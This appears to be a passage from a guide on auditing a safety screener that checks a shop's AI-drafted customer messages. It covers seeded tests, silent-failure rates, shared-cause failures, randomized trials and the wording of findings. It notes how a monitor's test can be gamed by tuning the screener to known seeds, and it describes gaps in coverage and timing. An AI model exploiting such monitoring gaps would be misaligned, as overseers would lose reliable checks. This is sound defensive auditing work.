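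A seeded test can become a target once engineers learn what it contains. If they know that the auditor's drafts mention heaters, they can tune the screener to catch heaters, and its score on the test will rise faster than its performance on everything else. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary the nature, timing and extent of their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. At the shop, the auditor should use each seed only once and keep the catch rate off the dashboard.

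The auditor can also detect the problem by comparing the screener's catch rate on seeds with its catch rate on unsafe messages that the outside readers found. If it catches 98 percent of the seeds and 60 percent of the real unsafe messages, the seeds no longer represent the hazard. The comparison takes more work than using seeds alone because the readers have to go through many ordinary messages to find a few unsafe ones.

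### How often to repeat the tests

A measure that passes a test can later fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a fault makes the screener score every draft 0. Messages keep going out, the dashboard still shows 100 percent, and the fault lasts until someone tests the screener or a customer complains.

Engineers have a standard calculation for such silent failures in shutdown valves and gas detectors. The version here follows Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Let r be the number of silent failures per year and T the number of years between tests. If failures come at a constant rate, the chance that the measure is dead at time t after a successful test is 1 − e^(−rt). Averaging this from one test to the next gives

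share of time dead = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT) ≈ rT/2

The approximation holds when rT is small, and has a simple explanation. The chance of a failure between two tests is about rT, and a failure happens on average halfway between them, so the measure is then dead for half the interval. With one failure every ten years on average, or r = 0.1:

| Time between tests | Approximation | Exact |
|---|---|---|
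| One month | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| One year | 5% | 4.8% |
| Five years | 25% | 21% |

The same number is the chance that the measure will not be working when a hazard arrives at a random moment. The auditor can also use it to decide how far back to look. A measure that fails a yearly test has been broken for about six months on average, so someone should examine the messages sent during that time.

Most tests of a reliable measure find no failures. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that fails twice in a million hours and is tested once a year. On average, it passes about 56 tests before its first failure. A manager might well cancel the tests after 20 years without a failure, but a site with 25 such components should expect to find one about every two years.

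The share of time a chain is not working is roughly the sum of the shares for its links. If each of four links fails silently at a rate of 0.1 a year and is tested once a year, each is not working about 5 percent of the time. The chain is not working about 18 percent of the time, slightly less than the sum of 20 percent because two links are sometimes down at once. An auditor who tests only the screener would report 5 percent.

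A backup helps less than people expect if one fault can disable both it and the original. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system that works as long as any two of its three sensors do. If 10 percent of each sensor's failures come from causes that disable all three, those shared causes still account for about 87 percent of the time the system is not working. At the shop, a second screener that reads from the same queue as the first would also stop if the queue stopped.

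A test can also miss some failures no matter how often the auditor repeats it. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) divides failures into those the equipment itself detects at once, those a periodic test reveals, and those only a real demand reveals. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (2016), Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic" for many applications.

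Suppose the yearly test detects four out of five failures, and only a full overhaul every five years detects the rest. With r = 0.1, failures of the first kind disable the measure about 4 percent of the time, and failures of the second kind about 5 percent. The second kind is rarer but causes more downtime because it goes undetected for longer. Testing every month would nearly eliminate the 4 percent but would not change the 5 percent.

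All these figures assume a constant failure rate, which suits a corroding valve better than software. Software usually breaks when somebody changes it, as the shop did when it added a messaging app and automatic rewriting. An auditor should therefore add a test after every change to the model, the screener or the message routes to the scheduled ones. Dussert uses the term "compliance fiction" for the belief that an AI system that passed an assessment on one date still complies later. Dussert adds that the system's behaviour can change even when nobody has changed the system, because customers start asking different questions. A few seeded drafts every week would catch both kinds of change sooner than an annual audit.

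### Varying the measure at random

The steps so far can show that a measure stops particular messages, but not whether it makes customers safer overall. Agents may become careless if they rely on the screener, or a customer whose message is held may give up and follow worse advice from elsewhere. The most direct test is to switch the measure off for a random half of cases and compare customer outcomes.

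For many measures this would be wrong or dangerous. The shop should not turn off the screener for half the customers who ask about heaters, and nobody should disable half the gas alarms in a refinery. Gabriel and colleagues say that even testing a safety system by deliberately upsetting the process it protects is often infeasible or dangerous.

An auditor can often test a measure without reducing anyone's protection by strengthening it at randomly chosen sites instead of withdrawing it. In the Gujarat experiment, the comparison plants kept the existing audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the system and not from better auditors.

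The auditor persuades the shop's engineers to increase the longest the chat system will wait for a score from two seconds to ten in a random half of October's chats. The outside readers examine 4,000 replies from each half. They find 36 unsafe replies (0.9 percent) with the short wait and 16 (0.4 percent) with the long one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred trials. The result shows that the score changes what customers receive when the system waits for it. The shop should also count the customers who gave up during the longer wait, since someone who leaves without an answer about an overheating heater may be worse off.

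The trial does not show that the screener prevents injuries. If one unsafe reply in a thousand leads to an injury, the 60,000 chats in each half would produce about 0.5 injuries with the short wait and 0.2 with the long one, a difference too small for any one-month trial to detect. The auditor can reasonably argue that fewer unsafe replies will mean fewer injuries, but should state that the trial did not measure this.

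Where even a stronger version is impractical, the organisation can introduce a new measure at its sites in random order. As a last resort, the auditor could compare messages sent during an accidental outage of the screener with messages sent just before it, but outages tend to happen at busy times, when the questions may also be different.

### Wording the finding

A finding of "effective" or "ineffective" would be misleading for the shop, whose screener stops more than a thousand drafts a month and lets hundreds of others through. Four separate statements are more useful:

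| Level | What the auditor must show | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | The measure is in place, and the auditor knows what it covers | Inspection, tracing cases in both directions |
| Operates | It produces its result for the cases it covers, in time to matter | Timestamps, re-performance, independent counts |
| Changes decisions | A different result or a different condition leads to a different outcome | Counts of overrides, seeded tests |
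| Reduces harm | People or property are safer with it than without it | Random variation with independent measurement of harm |

Evidence for one level should not count as evidence for the next. A measure also does not always have to meet the levels in order, since a dummy camera may reduce theft without operating. Each statement should give the period, the numbers and anything the auditor could not test. Auditors should not soften the wording just because no accident has happened yet. The PCAOB judges the severity of a weakness by whether the controls could reasonably fail to stop a serious error, even if no such error has occurred.

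For the shop, the finding could read:

> The shop's screener exists for email and chat but not for the messaging app, which carried 11,000 of 211,000 messages in September. It operates only in part. It scored 95 percent of September's messages, but only 78 percent before the customer received them. The dashboard figure of 100 percent excludes the messaging app and includes late scores. The screener sometimes changes decisions. The system held all 20 harmless drafts to which the auditor assigned a high score, but in chat, 720 of 1,200 flagged replies went out before their scores arrived. In email, 9 of 30 seeded dangerous drafts reached the auditor after automatic rewriting, and the warning for personal details missed all ten seeded cases. The audit did not show that the screener reduces harm. In a random trial, a longer wait for scores reduced unsafe chat replies from 0.9 to 0.4 percent,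 but the auditor did not measure injuries or losses to customers.
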